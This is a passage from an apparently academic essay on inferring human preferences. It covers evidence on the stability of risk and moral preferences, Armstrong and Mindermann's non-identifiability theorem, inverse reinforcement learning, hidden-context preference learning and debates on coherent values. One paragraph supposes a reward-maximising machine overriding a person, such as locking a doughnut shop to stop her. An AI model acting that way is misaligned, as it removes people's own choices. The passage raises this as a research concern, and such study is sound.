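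Bagaïni and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.61 for questionnaires about willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reports of risky activities and 0.25 for tasks. Correlations between repeated tests fell substantially as the years between tests increased. They fell less for tasks, where they were already low, but only about 2% of the correlations came from tasks. Questionnaire answers were most stable in middle age and slightly less stable overall than personality traits. Choices in tasks were less stable than people's reports of their emotions.

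Among the risky activities, reliability was 0.91 for smoking but only 0.18 for ethical risks. A preference learner couldn't conclude from the smoking figure that people have a stable preference for smoking. Bagaïni and colleagues note that reports of what people do also reflect addiction and opportunity, so someone who wishes he could stop may still smoke very consistently.

*Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) reviews experiments on patience and generosity as well as risk. Among studies with at least 100 people, correlations between the first test and a later one ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk and from 0.09 to 0.68 for patience. Only one study of social preferences was that large, and its correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.28. The correlations weren't clearly lower when more time had passed, which suggests they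 are low more because of noisy measurement than because people's preferences changed. These correlations may be too high overall, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to publish.

Chuang and Schechter followed households in rural Paraguay from 2002 to 2010. People's choices in the risk experiments were essentially unrelated from one year to another, and their choices in experiments on patience and generosity were only weakly related. Their answers to survey questions about social preferences were very stable. Thefts, illness and changes in income explained almost none of the changes in people's choices, as one would expect if those choices varied mostly because of noise. Chuang and Schechter suspect that the experiments were too hard for the participants, who had a median of five years of schooling.

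Better-educated participants seem to be more consistent. In *Measuring time and risk preferences*, Wölbert and Riedl (2013) tested 53 Dutch students twice, 5 to 10 weeks apart, and found correlations between the two tests of 0.36 to 0.68 for risk and 0.61 to 0.68 for patience. These measures matched the students' reported financial decisions but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other parts of life. In *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2016) report that six survey measures were remarkably stable in the aggregate between 2013 and 2015. Aggregate stability is easier to achieve than individual stability, because a group's average can stay the same while its members' answers change.

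Broad personal values, such as security, achievement and kindness to those close to us, seem to last longer than attitudes to particular risks. Kanwal and Tran describe them as relatively persistent, whereas immediate wants shift with hunger and stress. They cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that conditions early in life shape people's core values and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. This generational explanation works only if most adults keep much of what they valued when young. But people's priorities shift as they age, for example from novelty and the approval of their peers towards close relationships. Broad values also don't determine most choices. Someone who has always valued security could buy a house or keep her savings in the bank.

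### Stable differences between people

A high correlation between two tests shows that people kept their places relative to one another, but a utility function describes what one person prefers. If everyone became much more cautious by the same amount after a financial crash, the correlation between their scores before and after it would be 1, even though everyone's choices had changed.

A retest correlation can also be low because people are alike, even if each person is fairly steady. Suppose each person's score varies from day to day with a variance of 1. If the variance between people's true scores is 4, the correlation is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. If that variance is 0.25, the correlation is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, although each person is exactly as steady as before. Frey and colleagues checked whether this could explain the tasks' low correlations. It probably doesn't, since people's scores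 differed from one another about as much in the tasks as in the questionnaires about willingness to take risks.

Questionnaire answers could also be stable in a person whose preferences depend on context. To answer "Are you generally a person who takes risks?", people probably recall typical episodes from their lives, as Frey and colleagues suggest. Mara could truthfully say every year that she likes doughnuts a fair amount, even if her choice on a given afternoon depended on whether she had eaten lunch. Her answer would be useful for comparing her with her colleagues, but a machine could not use it to decide what to bring her at five o'clock. The stable general factor is therefore good evidence of lasting differences in temperament, but it is compatible with both a single utility function and a set of shards.

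### Asking who should get the kidney

Repeating the same question tests stability within a person more directly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the same cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10–18% of the time. They did so more often when they found a case difficult.

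That study had fewer than 50 participants, so Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger one. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. Each session had 60 pairs of hypothetical patients, who differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs.

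People departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were more consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features were evenly split. Keswani and colleagues say that the changes aren't just random noise, because they were associated with difficult cases, complicated ways of deciding and longer thought. But the Boltzmann rule also predicts more changes in difficult cases. With β = 1, a 6% rate of departure corresponds to a utility difference of 2.75 units between the patients, and a 20% rate corresponds to a difference of 1.4, so one fixed utility function with noise can produce both rates.

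The better evidence of real change is that people's answers drifted. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They also trained a learner on one session and tested it on later ones. For the 153 least stable people, the learner's errors increased with the number of questions since training, for three of the four training sessions. If the changes in people's answers had been pure noise, its errors would have stayed level.

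A learner trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for these people than for the 147 most stable. Part of this gap was unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question in different ways. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of 5 points, which was smaller only because it also predicted the stable people badly.

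Moral judgements also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues asked 719 people in six studies about dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others. People's judgements of which of two actions was more moral could reverse with the method of asking, much as their preferences between bets do. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared judgements about such dilemmas with answers to two questionnaires about moral values and found them all about equally stable. When people's answers did change, a change of mind did not easily explain it.

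In the kidney study, even the most stable people based their decisions on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case a learner should give more weight to their early answers. Or they may have worked out which features mattered to them, in which case it should give more weight to the late ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

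## What choices reveal when the decision procedure is unknown

Choices alone couldn't explain why people's answers in the kidney study changed, because a choice depends on both what a person wants and how she decides. AI researchers call the second part the planner, which includes careful calculation, forgetfulness, habit and bias. So even if everyone has a stable reward function, an observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from the same behaviour.

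### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume the learner already knows a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, so watching her longer would not help. The learner only has to split the policy into a reward and a planner, which turns rewards into policies. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is trivial, as they admit, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

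Suppose a simpler version of Mara always eats fruit when she is full and a doughnut when she is hungry. Three absurd explanations fit her choices perfectly, and versions of them fit anyone's choices.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows a fixed script and ignores rewards | 0 for everything |
| Greedy: takes whatever earns most right now | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |
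| Anti-greedy: takes whatever earns least right now | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |

The first account implies that she has no preferences, the second that she has never made a mistake, and the third that she has hated every snack she ever chose. A preference learner that relied on the third account would bring her a doughnut after lunch and fruit at five o'clock, the reverse of what she chooses.

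Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change how a person's options rank. The ambiguity left by an unknown decision procedure is much worse. If a machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits, but this preference does not rule out the absurd accounts, which are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each absurd account adds only a few lines to that program, such as "score 1 for whatever the policy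 does".

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a sensible planner and reward fit Mara's behaviour, we can put a minus sign in front of both. Under the new pair, she wants the reverse of what we thought and always pursues the reverse of what she wants. This pair predicts the same behaviour, and its description is hardly any longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that a sensible account would be more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of Mara's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. They argue for this but don't prove it. A few basic values and a general way of planning might generate a huge range of behaviour, which would make the sensible account very short. Even then, the absurd accounts would be about as short, since anyone can build them from the sensible one with a few extra lines. The result depends on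 using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation, and call these normative assumptions. These assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, most of us assume that nobody wants the opposite of everything they do. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data.

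The theorem applies to a learner that assumes nothing except simplicity, and every working system assumes more. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule has already assumed a planner, and it can't determine from its data whether that assumption is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any behaviour that gives every action a nonzero probability fits this kind of model under some reward. Rawat and Rust find one simply by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. This reward fits perfectly, even for someone choosing out of habit.

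### Watching people in different environments

Knowing the planner still leaves some doubt about the reward. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour fixes the reward only up to a term that depends on the state. If r is a reward that fits, so is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and h is any function of the state.

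The woman on the couch earned 1 per period for staying there, −2 for walking to the café in the rain and 3 per period for sitting in it, with a discount factor of 0.9. Let h be 0 on the couch and 30 in the café. The walk then earns −2 + 0.9 × 30 = 25, the café earns 3 + 0.9 × 30 − 30 = 0, and the couch still earns 1. Under this second reward, she loves walking in the rain and gets nothing from the café. Under either reward, setting out is worth 25 and staying on the couch forever is worth 10, so her behaviour is the same. But if she knows the café is closed, the first reward predicts that she will stay at home, and the second predicts that she will still go out in the rain.

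Watching her in both seasons would therefore settle the matter. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for two people who share a reward but live in environments that work differently, or who discount the future differently. A learner can recover the reward, up to an added constant, exactly when the two situations differ enough, which it can check by calculating the rank of a matrix. It can't do so if the state includes something that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather, so the woman's choices won't show that she is happier on sunny days whatever she does.

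Economists often assume instead that they know the reward for one action in every state, for example that doing nothing earns zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when conditions change.

The result of Rolland and colleagues assumes that a person has the same reward in different environments and that the learner knows the planner. Shard theorists doubt the first assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask how anyone could know the planner. Someone who always chose the worst option by one reward would make the same choices as someone who always chose the best option by the opposite reward, so seeing more environments would not help the learner tell them apart.

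### Building in particular mistakes

A learner can also use what psychologists know about the mistakes people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and temptation. In its model, a person divides the value of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. She may be naive, and expect to stick to her plans, or sophisticated, and foresee that she won't.

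Suppose k is 1, so that a meal's value is divided by one plus the number of steps to it. Alice values lunch at a vegetarian café at 11 and a doughnut at 6. The doughnut shop is five steps away, and the café is two steps beyond it. When she sets out, the café is worth 11 ÷ 8 = 1.4 and the doughnut 6 ÷ 6 = 1, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café 11 ÷ 3 = 3.7, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but expects that she would give in at the door. She takes a nine-step detour that avoids the shop, because the café is then worth 11 ÷ 10 = 1.1, still more than the doughnut's 1. A learner whose model left out temptation would infer that Alice prefers doughnuts, and might attribute Beth's detour to a preference for longer walks.

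The program that Evans and colleagues wrote considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error, and calculates how probable each is. They gave it three trips by one person, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and once took a detour to the café. It calculated a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a version that couldn't represent temptation favored doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the café, a slim majority that suggests people don't just count choices. When other participants explained single trips in their own words, they often mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing that a closer doughnut shop was open. The program could also represent these beliefs.

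The method assumes the list of possible mistakes is complete. If Alice went into the doughnut shop out of habit, the program would have to attribute her visit to taste, temptation, ignorance or chance. The test also uses human judgement as the standard, although people often overlook habit when they explain what others do. Evans and colleagues say finding a better standard is a priority.

Knowing that Alice gives in to temptation doesn't settle how to help her either. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that only maximises a person's reward can get more of it by overriding that person whenever they would choose badly. Such a machine might lock the doughnut shop to stop Alice. The split between planner and reward gives no weight to her deciding for herself.

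Temptation can also be hard to confirm, because a plan someone abandons usually leaves no trace in what she buys. In *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) examine an existing test of whether a person's spending fits a model of someone who, like Beth, foresees her own impatience. They prove that the test accepts spending the model could never produce. If prices fall in a certain pattern over three periods, it accepts any purchases, as long as she buys something in each period. Detours like Beth's are better evidence, since few people would make the effort unless they expected to be tempted.

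*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour follows from reward by studying cases where the researcher already knows the reward, instead of listing people's mistakes by hand. Sport provides some of these cases. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who clearly want to win each game they serve, so economists could infer the players' beliefs about where to aim. Learning from known rewards assumes that people plan the same way when their reward is unknown, which seems doubtful for a player who serves very well but can't keep to a diet.

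### Asking her, or looking inside

The theorem also applies to what Mara says she wants, because talking is behaviour. Her answers would fit a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants. To learn from them, a machine has to assume that she is sincere and knows herself. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that self-knowledge is reliable enough. The order of questions in a survey can change how people describe their values. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles in 1974 and then argued for one of the answers, some changed their minds about which choice was rational.

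This is a good reason not to treat a person's account of herself as conclusive, but a weak reason to ignore it. If a smoker says for years that he wants to quit, the most likely explanation is that he does. Nearly everyone also accepts the normative assumption that people usually mean what they say.

Evidence about how a decision happened would help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but he looks confident, and she calls his bet. She may want to win the money and expect to because her cards are strong. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and think from his manner that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both explanations predict the same call. We could tell them apart if we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on his face. For a real brain, that would mean knowing which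 activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

### Learning from someone who is still learning

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that when a person does not yet know what she likes, how much a preference learner can recover from her choices depends on how she learns.

A person's regret is the total she would have earned by always choosing the best option, minus what she did earn. She has "no regret" if her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as she makes more choices. Suppose a film viewer picks a thriller every night. She has no regret if thrillers are the only films she likes, or if she likes every genre equally. Her choices are the same in both cases, so no method can recover from them how much she likes comedies.

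A preference learner can recover a person's best option by guessing whatever she chose last time. Say she is choosing films, and her regret is the total value she loses by not always choosing the best one. If every film is worth between 0 and 1 to her, the total regret of the learner's guesses is at most 1 more than hers. For example, if her regret over a hundred choices is 10, the learner's is at most 11. When the best choice varies with the situation, the learner can guess whatever she last chose in that situation.

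The other kind of person also learns what she likes, but she keeps choosing by the Boltzmann rule, so she never settles on one option. As her estimates approach the truth, the share of times she picks each option approaches a fixed number. Suppose she ends up watching thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%. With β = 1, thrillers are worth ln(0.7 ÷ 0.2) = 1.25 more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = 0.69 more than documentaries. A learner can recover the whole reward function this way, apart from an added constant. If her choices also affect what happens next, the learner recovers the learned value of each action instead of the reward.

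A learner can recover the whole reward here only because she keeps making choices that are worse than her best. The learner also has to know β, since the reward differences would be half as large if β were 2. She must have tried every option, and the estimates are poor for those she rarely picks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann rule doesn't capture the limits of human thinking. If a real viewer found early on that she liked thrillers best and stuck to them, a learner could infer little from her choices about what to show her when there were none left.

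### When the learner can't see the context

The methods above assume that the learner can see the situation in which a person chooses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the learner's data. For the original Mara, whose preference between fruit and doughnuts is only a tendency, the hidden context is hunger. The table shows what a learner that applies the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 would infer about her, depending on when it observed her.

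| Choices the learner observed | Share of fruit | Utility of fruit minus utility of doughnut |
|---|---|---|
| Half when full, half when hungry | 50% | 0 |
| 80% when full | 65% | 0.62 |
| 80% when hungry | 35% | −0.62 |
| Only when full | 75% | 1.10 |
| Only when hungry | 25% | −1.10 |

Mara is the same in every row, so the first three figures reflect only how often the learner saw her hungry. More data would make this worse by making the learner more confident. After 1,000 choices, 80% of them made when she was full, it would estimate that the difference is between about 0.49 and 0.75, a range that excludes both of the values that describe her.

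With more than two options, the pooled figures can also get the order wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning with hidden context ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Suppose Mara is full 60% of the time and then always prefers fruit to a doughnut and a doughnut to a muffin. When she is hungry, she always prefers the doughnut to the muffin and the muffin to the fruit. Fruit wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it scores 60%. The doughnut wins 40% against fruit and 100% against the muffin, so it scores 70%, and the learner ranks it first. Without muffins among the options, the learner would have ranked fruit first, although Mara never prefers a muffin to a doughnut. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes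 the same defect in systems that learn from many people, where the rule can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. People could also exploit the rule. If the 60% were a group who wanted fruit, they could make it win by pretending to like doughnuts least.

The rule also ignores how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on getting into college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A minority need this information badly. Suppose it is worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the rest. Its average value is −0.8 + 4 = 3.2, but it loses 80% of its comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. The ranking learned from comparisons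 does match the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Hunger makes doughnuts more attractive and fruit less so, so it doesn't meet this condition.

They tested the idea on comparisons that companies use to train chatbots. For half of the pairs of answers, people had picked the more helpful one, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The learner wasn't given the standard used for each pair. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a learner trained only on the helpfulness judgements preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness judgements and 25% for one trained on both.

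Their remedy is to estimate a range of utilities for each answer instead of one number. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the mixture, so the method detected that something was missing. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut the 25% to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. Applied to Mara, the method would show that the value of a doughnut varies widely, but not that hunger is the reason.

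Later work has extended the theorem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) applies it to the next stage of training, which makes a chatbot more likely to give answers with high Borda scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single system serving several types of people does best by following their average reward, but that finding this average requires information about who made each choice. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves, without assuming that people have utilities, that the standard method finds the utility function that best matches their choices. For Ines, whose rule for choosing flats led her in a circle, that function gives the flats equal utility.

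A learner can use context that it can observe. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of how people think humanitarian aid should be shared out, contains several sets of weights and uses observed facts about each case to determine how much each set counts. For Mara, one set would apply after lunch and another at five o'clock, but only if the data include when she last ate.

A learner can sometimes detect a hidden context without knowing what it is. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a group of people whose answers to a question split evenly. Everyone might be wavering, half might firmly prefer each option, or nobody might have a preference and the question forced them to pick. Anonymous answers fit all three explanations equally well. Asking the same people twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, and letting people decline to choose shows how many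 have no preference.

The first method also works for one person at different times. If Mara is hungry half the time, her choices on two random occasions will differ 50% of the time. If we offer her the same choice twice in one sitting, only noise will make her answers differ, which happens 37.5% of the time. If she always had a 50% chance of choosing fruit, both rates would be 50%. The calculation assumes that her second answer doesn't depend on her first, but she might repeat herself to be consistent. Saravanan and colleagues have tested their methods only on simulated data.

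Suppose the learner does discover that hunger matters. It now has two accurate figures, 1.10 and −1.10, but a machine still has to decide what to bring Mara at five o'clock. It should bring the doughnut if hunger changes what a doughnut does for her, but fruit if hunger distorts a steady preference for fruit. Each explanation pairs a planner with a reward, and both pairs fit every choice she has made. Assuming that the right answer is the one she would give after thinking it over helps only if thinking it over would lead her to one answer.

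## Whether contextual motives settle into one objective on reflection

Suppose the simpler Mara, who always wants fruit when she is full and a doughnut when she is hungry, has to order her five o'clock snack a day ahead. If a colleague takes her order after lunch, she asks for fruit. If he comes at five, she asks for a doughnut. The snack arrives at the same time either way, so only her state when she orders differs. Those who accept the reflective claim, that a person's considered values amount to one utility function, expect her to settle on one order if she thinks it over. Others suspect that she could think for years and still want fruit after lunch and a doughnut at five.

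### Paying to go round in a circle

One argument for the reflective claim is that people without a consistent ranking lose out, and would change their preferences if they noticed. Ines prefers flat B to A, C to B and A to C. She rents A and will pay $50 to move to any flat she prefers. An agent moves her to B, then to C, then back to A. She is back in A and $150 poorer, and he can do the same next month. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, says that such an argument has to show someone paying for what she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which offers were coming. Ines has a good reason to drop one of her three preferences, but the argument doesn't show which one.

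A trader could do something similar to Mara if the office gave out vouchers for tomorrow's snack. Each day he charges her 50 cents after lunch to swap a doughnut voucher for a fruit one, and another 50 cents at five to swap it back. If she foresaw the second swap she could refuse the first, but she would then keep the doughnut voucher she didn't want at lunchtime. Infante and colleagues note that someone who never exchanges anything is also safe from such traders. Mara could keep whichever voucher she received and lose no money, but her snacks would then follow no ranking of fruit and doughnuts.

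### Subagents that make a deal

Wentworth argued in 2019 that a committee of subagents with vetoes can avoid exploitation without a utility function. Nate Soares persuaded him that the committee would still miss out on gains. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) revises the argument, using an imagined example in which the two choose a pizza together.

| Pizza | Worth to Wentworth | Worth to Lorell |
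|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Wentworth and Lorell get a few random offers to swap their current pizza for another, and accept only if both prefer the new one. Wentworth therefore vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Before the offers begin, they could agree to drop both vetoes. They would then sometimes end up with anchovy instead of mushroom, which Lorell prefers, and sometimes with pepperoni instead of anchovy, which Wentworth prefers. If both changes happen equally often, they get anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer.

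The two changes might not be equally common. Suppose dropping Wentworth's veto would turn mushroom into anchovy 5% of the time, and dropping Lorell's would turn anchovy into pepperoni 20% of the time. Lorell would gain 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 from the first change and lose 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from the second, so he would refuse. They can fix this by using a random draw so that Lorell drops his veto only one time in four. Anchovy is then as common as before, and each of them gains 0.05 on average.

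Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee has a reason to keep making such deals until its preferences fit a utility function. Nadia's jobs have the same structure, with A-minus corresponding to mushroom, A to pepperoni and B to anchovy. If she expected a long series of job offers, her career and family subagents could also gain from a deal.

They admit that their subagents ignore the future when accepting or refusing a swap, yet consider it when signing the contract. They also admit that subagents who expect different offers might find no odds that suit them both, though these subagents could perhaps bet with each other instead. Mara's case adds another difficulty, because her motives take turns rather than holding vetoes. Suppose fruit matters most to her on running days and a doughnut on cold days. A rule that assigned snacks by the day could serve both motives better than letting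 her order depend on when her colleague comes round. But at five o'clock on the day before a run, she would still want to change the order, so somebody would have to hold her to the rule.

### Never trading down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) argues that no one has proved that agents without a utility function must pursue strategies that are worse for them than some alternative. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent and does not address exploitation. The complete class theorem, which supporters of active inference cite, does address inferior strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

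One money pump targets incomplete preferences. Nadia has an offer of job A. A recruiter invites her to give it up for job B, and then to give up B for A-minus, which she likes less than A. She has no preference between A and B or between B and A-minus, so she may accept both times and end up with A-minus when she could have kept A.

Thornley answers that Nadia can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up A, she refuses A-minus and keeps B. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred A-minus to B. The policy could hurt her only if it ruled out an option and left her with something she liked even less. She would then like what remained less than the job she gave up, so if she had looked ahead she would have kept the job. The proof assumes that her preferences are transitive and that she knows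 which offers are coming. If she doesn't know, Thornley says, we can blame her loss on her ignorance rather than her preferences. He adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't work against someone like Nadia either.

This convincingly answers the claim that incomplete preferences lead to exploitation. It answers Wentworth and Lorell less well, because the policy only keeps Nadia from ending up with something worse than she gave up, while their deal would give her a better chance of job A. Their argument, however, depends on her having something like two subagents that can trade with each other. If she is undecided because she has never worked out what a career is worth, there are no subagents to make the deal.

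The policy would also mislead a preference learner. If the learner saw Nadia refuse to swap B for A-minus, it would probably infer that she prefers B, when she refused only because she once had A.

### Values that absorb other values

People may also unify their values without any threat of loss. Richard Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes a process in which someone comes to see her existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. A person with separate worries about polluted rivers and felled forests may become an environmentalist. A child who loves winning games may grow into an adult who wants large achievements. Utilitarians go furthest, replacing most of their moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. Ngo thinks people balance simplicity against conservatism, meaning keeping the values they already have.

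A reader objected that someone who cares about three things for their own sake has no reason to replace them with a fourth that summarises them. She would use the summary as a shortcut and keep checking it against the three things she wanted. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to check against. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may have no way to choose between them, or even to decide what counts as a lie. A broader value gives her answers but changes the values she started with. For example, she might conclude that honesty matters only because it usually helps people, and start lying when honesty doesn't help.

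Another reader suggested that people can settle such conflicts one at a time by adding exceptions, much as chess players' rules become more detailed with experience. That fits the studies of queue-jumping, where people judged each excuse differently. Ngo describes an opposite process, in which someone who at first cares about friendship in general comes to care mainly about particular friends. He concedes that the whole account is speculative.

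He also remarks that we rarely feel any urge to systematise our taste in food, so on his account Mara may never unify her snack orders. She might if she came to see fruit, sleep and exercise as parts of a concern for her health, and she would then order fruit at any hour. But she could as easily come to see doughnuts, music and long lunches as parts of enjoying life. Both values are simple and preserve something she already cares about.

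### Which ideal self?

Some philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person is what an idealised version of her would value. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, was drawn to this view but came to doubt that it yields a single answer. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" into a slot for its utility function. We could make the robot cleverer and check that the slot stayed the same. He assumes people have no such slot, only a jumble of beliefs, habits and feelings, so we have nothing fixed to check when asking whether an idealised version of a person still has the right values.

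Giving someone all the facts corrects some errors. A man who wants his puppy to be happy would stop worrying if he learned that it was an unconscious robot. Conflicts between things he wants for their own sake are harder to settle, and the order in which he learns the facts may affect how he resolves them. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist could regard reading it as brainwashing, even though anyone who had read it would call it enlightening. Similarly, if Mara read both a medical textbook and the memoir of a miserable dieter, she might settle on fruit if she read the textbook first and on doughnuts if she read the memoir first.

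A person could try to choose the right way of reflecting by her own standards, but those standards may conflict too. She could ask which method her ideal self would choose, but she would already need a method of reflection to work out who that self is. Choosing a method that approves of itself doesn't solve the problem, because brainwashing could produce someone who approved of having been brainwashed. She can also question any limit she sets on the reflection. If she settles on ten copies of herself thinking for a thousand years, for example, she can ask why not a hundred copies.

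Carlsmith allows that different routes of reflection might converge, and that even if they didn't, they could lead to many of the same values. He doubts that any plausible ideal version of him would devote its life to eating bricks. Mara's possible selves would similarly prefer a fresh doughnut to a stale one. Where such selves disagree, he thinks a person has to decide what to value and can't simply discover it. If that is right, a learner that extrapolated Mara's values would be making some of those decisions for her.

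### True preferences in economics

Economists who advise governments face the same problem, because they usually measure a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. Infante and colleagues call one common solution preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for example, want a cafeteria to display food so that customers choose what they would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. Another method is meant for a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model in which the patient distorts probabilities and dislikes losses, then removes both effects and acts on the preferences that remain.

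Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method. They separate the options from the conditions in which a person chooses, and rank one option above another only when she would choose it in all those conditions. Applied to Mara, this ranks a fresh doughnut above a stale one but does not rank fruit against the fresh doughnut. To rank more options, the economist may discard choices made in conditions that impaired her attention or self-control.

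The economist can't tell from Mara's choices which ones to discard. If he discarded those she made when hungry, he would rank fruit first. But if she will eat the snack at five o'clock, she may be better informed when hungry, since she knows how she will feel when it arrives. If he decided that being full impairs her imagination, he would rank the doughnut first.

To support their objection that purification assumes an inner rational agent, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then suppose he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this doesn't tell him how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If his reasoning leaves the two unranked, he makes no mistake by taking whichever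 is at the front. If we required him to have a complete ranking, he might have to make up part of it, and a made-up preference is hardly one that the ordinary Joe already has.

The objection doesn't cover every case. Infante and colleagues accept that households make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay too much for identical electricity. Defenders of purification can also do without the inner agent. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the view that people do well when they get what they would want if informed, against this and other objections. That view needs only a claim about what a better-informed Mara would want, but it doesn't give a single answer if she would want different things at lunch and at five. Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could impose a consistent set of preferences as a practical simplification, without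 claiming that people actually have those preferences, and a machine that had to order Mara's snack could do the same.

### When people see their own inconsistencies

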